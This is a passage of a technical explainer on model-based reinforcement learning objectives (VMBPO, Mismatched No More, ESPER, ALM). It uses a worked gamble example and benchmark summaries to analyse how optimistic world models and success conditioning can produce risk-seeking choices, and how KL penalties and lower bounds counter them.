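| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.10 | 2.05 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.46 | 2.24 | B |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 2.43 | A |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.96 | 2.66 | A |

At $\eta = 1$ the model predicts a return of 2.76 from A. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.33 for distorting the odds leaves 2.43, which is still above 2.3, so VMBPO ranks A first even though its true mean is only 2. At $\eta = 0.5$ the penalty is large enough to reverse the ranking, although the predicted return of A is still above 2.3. The switch happens near $\eta = 0.64$. But no value of $\eta$ is safe in general, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\eta$.

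The policy shifts toward A gradually. If it starts at even odds and each M-step copies the policy found in the E-step, each round at $\eta = 1$ multiplies the odds of A by 1.14. The policy picks A 53% of the time after one round and 94% after twenty.

### Is the objective above or below the true return?

Chow and colleagues present $\mathcal{L}$ as a lower bound, while Eysenbach and colleagues say that VMBPO maximises an upper bound. Both are correct, because they refer to bounds on different quantities. $\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds the log-probability of success, and that log-probability is at least $\eta$ times the expected return.

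A model that matches reality pays no KL charge. If $q$ also uses the current policy, $\mathcal{L}$ is then exactly $\eta$ times the true expected return $J_p(\pi)$. The E-step looks for a $q$ with a higher score, so at its optimum it can't finish lower:

$$\eta\, J_p(\pi) \;\le\; \max_q \mathcal{L}(q,\pi) \;=\; \log \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\left[e^{\eta R}\right].$$

With a badly trained model, $\mathcal{L}$ can still fall below the true return. For example, if the model assigns probability 1 to A returning 1, $\mathcal{L}$ is only 0.31 at $\eta = 1$. So during training, $\mathcal{L}$ is not a reliable upper or lower bound on expected return.

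How far above the true return does the optimum lie? Eysenbach and colleagues use a standard approximation for small $\eta$:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\left[e^{\eta R}\right] \approx J_p(\pi) + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

Option A has a variance of 1, so the approximation gives 2.05 at $\eta = 0.1$, matching the table. At $\eta = 1$ it gives 2.5, slightly more than the exact 2.43. The extra term rewards unpredictable returns, so an agent that maximises the sum will accept a lower average return for more variance. Eysenbach and colleagues designed their own objective to avoid this and tested it against VMBPO.

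### The benchmark results

Chow and colleagues compared VMBPO with five algorithms from 2018 and 2019 on a simulated pendulum-balancing task and five robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With the best settings for each algorithm, VMBPO had the highest average return on four of the six tasks. Its closest rival was usually MBPO, which fits its model by maximum likelihood. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, VMBPO scored 2,695 and MBPO 2,203. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the scores were 3,592 and 3,575. The standard deviations on these tasks ranged from about 800 to 1,100, so VMBPO's lead is modest on Hopper and negligible on Walker2D. On HalfCheetah, PETS scored 13,273 and VMBPO 10,712, though PETS's results varied far more.

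VMBPO was also less sensitive to its settings. Averaged over all the settings and random seeds tested, it came first on every task, though this comparison left out two of the five rivals, PETS and STEVE. A simpler variant, which did not use the model in the E-step, was unstable. It had to learn from exponentials of sampled values, which amplify noise, and it scored only 4,647 on HalfCheetah.

These results show that the method was competitive with others of its time, but they provide little evidence about the danger of risk-seeking. MuJoCo's locomotion tasks are deterministic or nearly so, so they have few lucky outcomes whose probability the model could exaggerate.

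### Policies that imitate lucky episodes

An agent can make the same error without a world model. The Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) is trained on recorded episodes to predict each action from the preceding states and actions and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return and takes the actions it predicts, which are its estimate of what past agents did in the episodes that went well.

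If the records contain both options of the gamble and the policy is asked for a return of 3, it will always choose A, because B never returns 3, and will get 2 on average. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which asking for even a modest return fails. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain both equally often, a third of the episodes that paid 1 come from the second action. A policy that imitates these episodes will take the second action a third of the time and average −0.17. More data can't help, because selecting only episodes that paid 1 leaves out those in which the same gamble lost.

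Their main theorem states when this kind of training works. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a policy trained this way reliably reaches a goal if and only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the predicted state transitions:

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, \text{goal reached}).$$

Levine's fix holds the dynamics at their true values, which imposes the same equality. Conditioning on a high return usually violates that equality in a random environment, because if we know that a gambler won, we can infer something about how the dice landed.

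Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each episode with an average over similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into groups, and a second is trained to predict the next state from the group label. The sorting network is trained to make the label useless for that prediction. The label must also help to predict the agent's actions, which prevents the sorting network from putting every episode into one group. ESPER then trains the policy on each group's average return. In the gamble, an ideal sorting would put all the A episodes in one group, with an average of 2, and all the B episodes in another, with an average of 2.3. A request for 2.3 would then lead to B.

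They tested it on three tasks with built-in randomness. The first was a gambling task like the example, but with a third action. The second was Connect Four against an opponent that leaves the rightmost column open 20% of the time. Part of the data came from a player that always used that column and so won only when the opponent failed to block it. The third was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where making a 128 tile earned a reward of 1. They also tested conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns cautious value estimates from recorded data. The table gives each method's best average return.

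| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, since its text says that conditioning on return achieved no more than 0.2. Either figure is well below ESPER's. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the five million steps didn't improve the Decision Transformer, as the theory predicts, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested returns. But Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem. Their remedy also needs a reasonably good dynamics model, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

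The evidence from applied work is less clear. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) found no clear correlation between requested and achieved rewards. Randomness in the environment seemed to do less harm than randomness in the recorded actions, though the paper calls this observation anecdotal. In games, a high return may also reflect a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier method that addresses this by conditioning on the worst-case return, but notes that the method estimates that return accurately only when transitions are deterministic.

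### When imitating success is safe

Imitating successful episodes is still common, including in the training of language models. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defends it with a more modest claim. For tasks that end in success or failure, he considers a new policy that takes each action as often as it occurred in the successful episodes, and proves that its success rate is never lower than that of the policy that produced the data. The new policy copies the actions but not the luck, yet actions that raise the chance of success still become more common.

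The improvement can be tiny. In one of Russo's examples, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the original policy chooses between them at random. Imitating its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, about 1% of the possible gain. He proves that the relative improvement in a state depends on how much the choice of action affects the chance of success there, so the policy hardly changes when the outcome is mostly luck.

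In text generation, the next state is the existing text with one more token (a word or part of a word) added. These transitions are deterministic, so selecting successful answers can't make favorable transitions look more likely than they are.

The guarantee covers only the event that counts as success. Researchers often turn a numerical return into success or failure by setting a threshold. Russo shows that this can speed up improvement but may favour the wrong behaviour. In the gamble, suppose the original policy picks A and B equally often and only a return of 3 counts as success. Imitating the successes leads to a policy that always picks A. Its success rate doubles from 25% to 50%, as the theorem allows, but its average return falls from 2.15 to 2.

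## Mismatched No More: a joint objective that stays below the true return

VMBPO scores returns through an exponential, so it can choose a gamble with a lower mean return. Mismatched No More (MnM), an algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022, has similar parts but takes the logarithm of the reward. Its model still predicts 2.5 for option A, whose true value is 2, but the agent chooses by an objective that can't exceed the logarithm of the true expected return.

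### The bound for a single step

The agent wants to know the expected return under the real probabilities $p$, but its samples come from the model $q$. It can correct for this by weighting each sample by $p/q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[R] = \sum_x p(x)R(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,R(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p}{q}R\right].$$

MnM requires every reward to be positive, so we can take logarithms. Jensen's inequality then gives:

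$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log R + \log\frac{p}{q}\right] = \mathcal{L}(q).$$

(If the model rules out some real outcomes, the weighted average leaves them out and comes out too low, so the bound still holds.)

The quantity in brackets is the augmented reward, and its first term is the log of the task reward. The second term is negative for outcomes that the model makes more likely than they really are. Its average under the model is $-D(q \,\|\, p)$, a KL penalty for differing from the true probabilities.

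A little algebra shows how far below the truth the objective lies. Let $q^*$ again be the distribution that weights each outcome's true probability by its return. Substituting this into $\mathcal{L}$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \log \mathbb{E}_p[R] - D(q \,\|\, q^*).$$

The shortfall is the KL divergence of the model from $q^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the model equals $q^*$. Training the model to raise $\mathcal{L}$ therefore moves it towards $q^*$, which differs from the true distribution unless every outcome has the same return.

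### Five models of the same gamble

For option A, the best model assigns probability 0.75 to a return of 3. The table compares it with four other models. The last column is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, which puts the objective back on the scale of returns.

| Model's probability of a 3 | Predicted return | Average log return | KL charge | Objective $\mathcal{L}$ | $e^{\mathcal{L}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
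| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.275 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 1.15 |
| 0.50 (the truth) | 2.0 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 (the best model) | 2.5 | 0.824 | 0.131 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 0.989 | 0.368 | 0.621 | 1.86 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 1.50 |

No model of A scores above $\log 2$, or 0.693. Option B has only one outcome, so an accurate model of it scores $\log 2.3$, about 0.833, and the agent correctly chooses B. The agent would have chosen A if it had used the best model's plain prediction of 2.5.

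The true odds score lower than the distorted ones, so the objective rewards the model for being wrong. The penalty in the augmented reward protects the agent, and with the best model it cancels the optimism exactly. A return of 3 scores $\log 3 + \log(0.5/0.75)$ and a return of 1 scores $\log 1 + \log(0.5/0.25)$, and both equal $\log 2$.

The agent needs both the logarithm and the KL penalty. Without the logarithm, subtracting the penalty from the plain prediction gives 2.5 − 0.13 = 2.37, which is still above 2.3. Without the penalty, A scores 0.824 and narrowly loses to B, but the model can still move to predicting a certain 3, which scores 1.099.

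How optimistic is the best model in general? Its predicted return is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[R] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[R^2]}{\mathbb{E}_p[R]} = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean. The overestimate under the plain reward is the variance divided by the mean, or 1/2 for option A. It can be far larger for a long shot. If an option returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0.01 otherwise, its mean is about 1, and the best model predicts about 99.

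For small $\eta$, VMBPO's best model overestimates by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, so MnM is about as optimistic as VMBPO with $\eta = 1/\mu$. In the gamble, VMBPO learns the same model as MnM when $\eta$ is 0.549, but it values A at 2.26, while MnM values it at 2.

MnM also has no setting that depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every return leaves $q^*$ unchanged. However, adding a constant to every return does change $q^*$. If we add 100, A's return becomes 101 or 103, and the overestimate shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.01. A designer who adds a constant to make all rewards positive therefore also changes how optimistic the model is.

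### The bound for longer episodes

Most tasks pay rewards at many steps. To extend the bound, Eysenbach and colleagues treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as a probability of continuing. Suppose that an episode stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and let $H$ be the step at which it stops. The discounted return then equals the expected reward at step $H$, divided by $1-\gamma$. The proof has five steps:

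1. Take the logarithm of that expression, which gives $-\log(1-\gamma)$ plus the log of the expected reward at $H$.
2. Use Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside the average over stopping times.
3. Switch from real trajectories to model trajectories by weighting each one by the ratio of its two probabilities. The policy's action probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves a product of $p/q$ over the transitions.
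4. Use Jensen's inequality again to move the logarithm inside the average over model trajectories. The product becomes a sum of $\log(p/q)$ terms.
5. Average over stopping times. The term for step $t$ counts only if the episode lasts that long, which has probability $\gamma^t$, so the usual discounting returns.

The result is a lower bound on the log of the true expected return:

$$\log J_p(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(q,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\right],$$

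$$\tilde r_t = (1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log\frac{p_t}{q_t} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the real and modelled probabilities of the transition that follows. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect any choice. Wei and colleagues give a shorter derivation that leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of $\log r$, but the inequality can fail without it. If the reward is 2 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is 200 and its log is 5.3, while the discounted sum of the logs is 69.

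The bound holds for every model and every policy. Eysenbach and colleagues contrast it with an earlier lower bound that holds only near the previous model and policy, and they believe theirs is the first global lower bound for model-based reinforcement learning. They also derive a version for tasks with a goal but no reward function. This version bounds the log-probability density of being at the goal.

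### A safe bound can still pick the wrong policy

The second step of the proof can make the bound favour a worse policy. It replaces the log of the average reward over time with the average of the logs, and the two differ whenever rewards vary from step to step. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can choose between two policies. One earns 2.1 at every step, and the other alternates between 1 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true returns are 210 and about 249, so the second policy is better. But the best possible $e^{\mathcal{L}}$ is 210 for the first and about 199 for the second, so an agent that maximises the bound picks the first.

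The model and policy in MnM share one objective, but it isn't quite the return. Eysenbach and colleagues give a second bound that removes the difference. It replaces $\gamma^t$ with learned weights, which are optimal when proportional to the discounted reward at each step. They prove that this bound equals the log of the true expected return when the weights and the model are both optimal, but they haven't found an algorithm that maximises it.

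The proof that the best model weights each trajectory by its return also belongs to this second version. For the simpler bound, the best model follows from maximising one transition at a time, and has the form

$$q(s' \mid s,a) \propto p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\gamma V(s')},$$

where $V$ is the value of the augmented rewards. This resembles VMBPO's model, except that $V$ here is built from logarithms. In the one-step gamble, with no discounting, $V$ is $\log R$, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the two versions agree.

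Over many steps, the model that makes the second bound exact may need memory. Suppose the agent has already earned 10 when it reaches option A. The total return will be 11 or 13, so the weights are 11 to 13 instead of 1 to 3, and the model should predict a 3 with probability 0.54. An ordinary dynamics model sees only the current state and action, so it can't account for the 10 already earned. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks or transformers might therefore speed up learning even in tasks where the real environment has no memory.

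The proof allows $q$ to be any distribution over trajectories, so $q$ can reweight the agent's actions as well as the outcomes of those actions. A usable model controls only the transitions, so it can't reweight the actions. If the policy picks A and B equally often, the log of its expected return is 0.765 (the return is 2.15), but the best score such a model can reach is 0.763. This gap is harmless here because the score still rises as the policy moves towards B.

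### How a classifier estimates the penalty

The agent doesn't know $p$, so it can't compute $\log(p/q)$ directly. MnM estimates it with a classifier, a network trained to tell recorded next states from generated ones. Suppose it sees equal numbers of both for the same state and action. The best possible estimate of the probability that $s'$ is real is then

$$C(s,a,s') = \frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s,a)+q(s'\mid s,a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{p}{q}.$$

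In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues had already used classifiers to correct rewards when an agent trains in one environment and will act in another with different dynamics. In MnM, the learned model takes the place of the training environment.

The algorithm alternates between three kinds of update, and occasionally collects new experience in the real environment:

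- The classifier learns from pairs of next states, one recorded and one generated, that follow the same recorded state and action. It raises $\log C$ for the recorded one and $\log(1-C)$ for the generated one.
- The model generates next states from recorded states and actions, and changes to raise $V(s') + \log\frac{C}{1-C}$. It gains both by reaching valuable states and by fooling the classifier.
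- The policy trains on generated transitions with the augmented reward, using a network that estimates the value of each action. The classifier supplies the penalty.

The first two updates resemble a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. A GAN's generator is rewarded only for realism, but the model here is also rewarded for predicting high-value states. The policy is penalised for entering states where the classifier can easily recognise the model's predictions. Using a GAN as the model and training the policy on the unmodified reward would not maximise the bound.

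All of this assumes a Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one given the true probabilities. In the gamble, when the model gives a 3 probability 0.75, the right output for a 3 is 0.40. An output of 0.45 raises A's score to the equivalent of 2.33, which is enough to reverse the agent's choice. If the classifier can't tell real from generated outcomes, it always outputs 0.5 and the penalty disappears. The model then predicts a 3 with certainty, and the agent chooses A, expecting 3 but getting 2 on average.

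Small errors also add up over an episode. The penalty at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ these weights sum to 100. If the classifier understates the penalty by 0.01 at every step, the estimated objective is too high by 1, which corresponds to overestimating the return by a factor of 2.7. The theorem covers only the exact objective, so a policy trained on the estimate can still exploit its errors.

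### Lucky breaks, impossible events and disasters

If an event can't happen, $p$ is zero and $\log(p/q)$ is minus infinity for any model that gives the event a positive probability. No reward can offset that. A model of option A can exaggerate the chance of a 3 by any amount and incur only a finite penalty, but the penalty is infinite if it gives any probability to an impossible return of 5. The formula for $q^*$ also keeps the probability of impossible events at zero.

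As with VMBPO, the model can therefore be optimistic only if the environment is random. In a deterministic environment, it has to predict the one possible result or incur an infinite penalty. In practice, the classifier learns from finite data and can't distinguish an impossible event from a rare one missing from that data, so the penalty for predicting an impossible event is finite and may not be large.

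The penalty for ruling out a bad event that does happen is much smaller. In the earlier example, an action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses a million. VMBPO's kind of inference ignores the disaster and values the action at about 0.99. MnM requires positive returns, which we can get by adding 1,000,001 to all of them. The action's mean return is then about 990,002, against 1,000,001 for doing nothing. MnM's best score is the log of the mean return, so it correctly ranks doing nothing first.

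But the agent gets this right without ever seeing the disaster. The best model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million, so it almost never appears in imagined episodes. The only trace of it is a penalty of 0.01 on the ordinary outcome, which the model makes slightly too likely. To detect that small excess, the classifier has to output 49.75% instead of 50%. An ideal classifier can do that, but a trained network could easily miss the difference, and then the agent would take the action.

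### Bounds that don't pay the model for value

A joint objective can stay below the true return without making the model optimistic. *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (2022) starts from the predicted return and subtracts an upper limit on the prediction gap:

$$J_p(\pi) \;\ge\; J_q(\pi) - \big|J_p(\pi) - J_q(\pi)\big|.$$

Training alternates between the model and the policy, as in MnM. But the model's part of the objective reduces to minimising a weighted KL divergence from the recorded data, so accuracy matters most on the transitions with the most weight, and predicting high rewards does not in itself lower the loss. With enough data on option A, such a model would predict even odds.

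*The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) derives another joint objective by splitting up the performance gap between the learned policy and the best one. The learned policy only has to do nearly as well in the model as the model's optimal policy, in the states that the best real policy would visit.

MnM's optimism is deliberate. Eysenbach and colleagues expected it to help with exploration, because an agent may learn sooner how to reach a distant reward in the real environment if the model makes that reward easier to reach in imagined rollouts.

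### Tests in small grid worlds

Mismatched No More tests its joint objective on problems small enough to list every state. In the main experiment, the agent had to cross a 10×10 grid with obstacles, starting from the top-left cell. Half the time, a random move replaced the one it chose. The reward was 0.001 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal. The paper's method, MnM, solved the task faster than both Q-learning and VMBPO when tested in the real dynamics. In MnM's model, the random moves pushed the agent towards the goal instead of going equally in all directions.

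This experiment is the clearest evidence that the model's optimism can speed up learning. But for this task, Eysenbach and colleagues computed MnM's model from the true transition probabilities and the learned values rather than learning it from data. All the methods received the same amount of experience, so MnM had extra information because ordinary Q-learning doesn't use the transition probabilities. The experiment shows what the ideal distortion can do, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn that distortion from data.

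Mismatched No More also tests the augmented reward with each half removed in turn. Without the logarithm, the agent did much worse. Removing the classifier term made little difference and may even have helped slightly. A likely reason is that the best move in most cells is the same whether the noise is random or helpful, so an inflated prediction rarely changes the agent's choice. The gamble is different because the agent has to choose between the inflated option and a sure thing.

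#### A model too coarse to see the walls

The classifier mattered more when the model couldn't be accurate. On a 15×15 grid with no randomness, the model had to use the same dynamics for all the cells in each 3×3 block. When only some cells in a block were next to an obstacle, the model averaged their dynamics and predicted that the agent had some chance of walking through walls. The classifier term penalized moves near the obstacles, and the agent went around them. Without the term, the agent tried to go through the wall and never reached the goal.

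The theory couldn't apply here in its exact form because a coarse model always gives some probability to impossible moves, which made the penalties infinite. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the best policy would avoid those cells, but infinite values are hard to optimise. They used label smoothing, which keeps the classifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1 and so makes the penalty finite. They also computed the classifier from the true and learned dynamics instead of training it. The result shows that the right penalty can correct a bad model, though a trained classifier would have to learn where the walls are from data.

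#### The risky state

"Mismatched No More" compares how MnM and VMBPO handle risk in a problem with three states. The agent could move left to a safe state or right to one with a slightly higher reward. In the right-hand state, "wind" blew the agent back out half the time, so going left earned more on average. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO went right and got lower returns that varied much more.

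VMBPO's variance term predicts this behaviour, which is the same mistake as choosing A over B. The paper uses $\eta = 1$ for VMBPO. A small enough $\eta$ would probably have reversed the choice, as it does in the gamble, so the test shows only that VMBPO can be risk-seeking.

#### Checking the bound

Eysenbach and colleagues then computed the objectives directly on the noisy 10×10 grid. MnM's objective stayed below the log of the expected return throughout. When they left out the whole reward augmentation, or only the logarithm, the objective overestimated the return.

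For this check, they raised the reward for an ordinary step from 0.001 to 1, which makes the bound much tighter. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to reach the goal without any noise and then stays there, with their discount factor of 0.9. If ordinary steps pay 1, the return is 41 and the bound is 22. If they pay 0.001, the return is 35 but the bound is only 0.25, even with a perfect model, because the logarithms of the tiny early rewards greatly lower the average. In tasks with rare rewards, the bound still holds but is nearly useless for predicting the return.

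The version of MnM that updates all states at once diverged unless each new model and policy was averaged with the previous one. This happened even though each exact update of the model or the policy should raise the same bounded quantity.

#### Using the distorted model for other goals

A model distorted to favor one goal might mislead an agent that has another. Mismatched No More tested this by taking the dynamics learned on the noisy grid, moving the goal, and running Q-learning with either those dynamics or the true ones. The test covered three new goals, with five random seeds each. Two of the goals required going around the same wall as the original. On one of these, only the agent with the distorted dynamics solved the task, while on the other the two agents did about equally well.

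The distortion also made little difference for the third goal, which was less like the original. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't seem to hurt on dissimilar tasks, but their evidence is a single goal, which they describe as much easier than the others. A harder test would put the goal where the distorted noise pushes the agent away from it.

In most of these experiments, the penalty or the model came from known probabilities. On robot tasks, where the agent has to learn both, Eysenbach and colleagues left the classifier term out of the policy's reward because it lowered returns.

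## What happened when the joint objectives were scaled up

The penalty that protects an MnM agent from its optimistic model also discourages exploration. To explore, an agent has to visit states where its model is inaccurate, and the classifier term lowers the reward in those states. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that some exploration methods instead reward the agent for model error. In an early test, where a robot arm had to open a drawer, the classifier term significantly reduced returns. Their algorithm for robot tasks, MnM-approx, therefore trains the policy on the plain reward and keeps the optimistic objective for the model.

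### A self-serving model in practice

The model in MnM-approx is still trained to raise $V(s') + \log\frac{C}{1-C}$, but $V$ is now a sum of plain rewards, with no logarithm and no penalty. With a perfect classifier, the best model has the same form as VMBPO's with $\eta = 1$, and it predicts a return of 2.76 for option A. VMBPO values A at only 2.43 because it subtracts a penalty. The MnM-approx agent would choose A over the certain 2.3, expecting 2.76, and get 2. The lower bound no longer holds, so a high predicted return guarantees nothing about the real one. The penalty still limits how far the model can distort the odds, but it doesn't enter the policy's value estimates, which formally makes this a self-serving model.

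Dropping the logarithm also makes the distortion depend on the size of the rewards. Suppose two next states are equally likely and have values of 1,000 and 1,010. The best model makes the better state about 1% more likely than the other with the logarithm, and about 22,000 times more likely without it.

The robot tasks are deterministic, so an ideal model would still have to predict the one possible result, but the trained models didn't. In a pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. On HalfCheetah, the model's predictions made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that a network with limited capacity can't predict the dynamics exactly, so it models deterministic dynamics as random, which allows its predictions to be optimistic.

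Their classifier may also have penalized false predictions only lightly. They smoothed its labels, apparently so that its target output on generated transitions was 0.1 instead of 0. That would cap the penalty at $\log 9$, about 2.2, however unrealistic the prediction.

Other design choices limit the optimism. The value term enters the model's training only after 200,000 batches, and it uses the lower of two value estimates. The model also predicts just one step ahead from recorded states. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried longer imagined episodes on the drawer task, returns fell.

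### Results against a model trained for accuracy

Eysenbach and colleagues mainly compared their method with MBPO, which trains its model by maximum likelihood. They gave both methods the same model architecture and policy update, so the comparison mostly tests how the model is trained. They used at least three random seeds per experiment.

On three locomotion tasks from the Gym benchmark, MnM-approx and MBPO did about equally well. MnM-approx beat VMBPO on all three, with one-sided p-values of 0.04, 0.00 and 0.03, though the VMBPO results came from Chow and colleagues' paper rather than new runs. The differences were larger on ROBEL, a set of manipulation tasks where contact between objects makes the dynamics hard to model. MBPO did poorly on three of the four tasks. MnM-approx beat it on all four ($p \le 0.03$), and beat a method with no world model on two ($p \le 0.02$).

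Two other remedies for objective mismatch, a value-aware loss and maximum likelihood with more weight on high-value transitions, performed poorly on the one ROBEL task used to test them.

These results show that a model objective with an optimistic term can work on harder tasks, but don't show that the optimism helped. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that MnM-approx did better on ROBEL because its GAN-like model was more accurate.

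### Why an optimistic model might be exploited less

On the drawer task, MnM-approx also produced more accurate and more stable value estimates than MBPO. MBPO's estimates became very large, which suggests that its policy was exploiting errors in the model. The difference is surprising because only MnM-approx trains its model to predict valuable states.

One possible reason is the direction of the KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises $D(p \,\|\, q)$, which heavily penalises a model for leaving out real outcomes but penalises it less for adding false ones. If we fit a normal distribution to option A this way, it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and gives a 16% probability to returns above 3, which never occur. A policy could learn to seek out states where such false outcomes look valuable. MnM's classifier scores the transitions the model generates, so it penalises false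 outcomes directly. The model may then overestimate the chance of real successes but predict fewer impossible ones.

Exploration could also help, because an agent that goes where the model's predictions are too optimistic collects data that can correct them. This also corrects errors that lead the agent somewhere useless, but the agent then learns less about the task.

The evidence for this is thin. Eysenbach and colleagues picked the drawer task for this analysis because the two methods performed noticeably differently on it. In two of the five runs on that task, the models seem not to have converged, while the other three had much lower prediction error than the maximum-likelihood model. A version with the classifier but without the value term would show whether the optimism or the GAN-like training caused the difference, but they don't report one for the robot tasks.

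### Aligned Latent Models

In *Simplifying Model-Based RL*, Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder on the same objective as the model and the policy. Their algorithm, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), uses the encoder $e(z \mid s)$ to compress each observation into a representation $z$ of 50 numbers. A latent model $m(z' \mid z,a)$ predicts the next representation, and the policy chooses actions based on $z$.

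MnM's penalty depends on the unknown probability of the next observation. ALM avoids this by measuring consistency between representations. Its augmented reward is

$$\tilde r_t = (1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log e(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The last two terms compare the encoder's representation of the actual next observation with the model's prediction. The real transition probabilities cancel in the derivation because ALM changes only the source of the representations, not the dynamics of the observations. The agent can compute this penalty directly on recorded data. Imagined actions have no real next observation, so ALM uses a classifier to estimate the penalty when it trains the policy.

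The model runs for only $K$ steps, after which a value estimate stands in for the rest of the episode:

$$\log\big((1-\gamma) J_p(\pi)\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t \tilde r_t + \gamma^K \log Q(s_K,a_K)\right].$$

Here $Q$ is the true value of the last state and action, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Ghugare and colleagues prove that the bound holds for any encoder, model and policy, and that it gets looser as $K$ grows. A small $K$ also has a drawback, because the agent has to learn $Q$ and can overestimate it. MnM's bound is the special case where $K$ is infinite and the encoder leaves the observation unchanged.

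The algorithm Ghugare and colleagues ran departs from this theory by giving the penalty in the policy's objective a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, which slightly improved results, and by dropping the logarithms of the reward and value. They say that the objective is then not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

They do offer a justification for dropping the logarithm. If we add a large constant $a$ to every reward, the logarithm becomes almost a straight line:

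$$a\big(\log(r+a) - \log a\big) \approx r.$$

In a test with $a = 10{,}000$, the version with the logarithm did about as well as the version without it. But the same algebra multiplies the penalty by $a$, so the version with the guarantee needs a penalty 10,000 times as heavy relative to the reward, whereas ALM makes the penalty lighter.

### Five tasks, five seeds

Ghugare and colleagues tested ALM with $K=3$ on five simulated locomotion tasks, using 200,000 steps of real experience and five random seeds. Their closest comparison was SAC-SVG, which also trains its policy by following gradients through a learned model, but trains that model to reconstruct observations. The table gives average returns and standard deviations for four of the tasks.

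| Task | ALM | Best earlier method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (simplified) | 5306 ± 437 | 1470 ± 794 (SAC) |
| Ant (simplified) | 4887 ± 1027 | 4473 ± 893 (SAC-SVG) |
| HalfCheetah | 10789 ± 366 | 9220 ± 1431 (SAC-SVG) |
| Walker2D | 3006 ± 1183 | 878 ± 1533 (SAC-SVG) |

On the fifth task, Hopper, ALM averaged 2,546 and SAC-SVG did better. ALM's lead on Humanoid is far too large to be noise, but its lead on Ant is well within the noise. ALM also needed about as little data as MBPO and REDQ, which rely on ensembles of networks, and took about a sixth of the time to train.

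### The optimistic term had little effect

Ghugare and colleagues removed parts of the objective one at a time. The results differed sharply:

- The consistency term in the training of the encoder and model was crucial.
- The classifier penalty in the policy's reward made learning more stable, especially on Ant and Walker2D.
- The value term, which rewards the encoder and model for predicting valuable states, had little effect.

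The first of these tests nearly creates a purely self-serving model. Without the consistency term, the encoder and model can improve their score only by producing representations that the reward and value networks rate highly. In this test, the encoder gave different states the same representation. On a recorded HalfCheetah run, the model's predictions diverged from the real representations after two steps, versus about twenty with the full method.

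Ghugare and colleagues suggest that the value term mattered so little because the learned value estimates were already too high, and so already encouraged exploration. They list the lack of benefit as a limitation and propose looking for tasks where an optimistic latent model would help. It is unclear whether their test removed the predicted rewards along with the final value. If it kept those rewards, some of the incentive for optimism remained.

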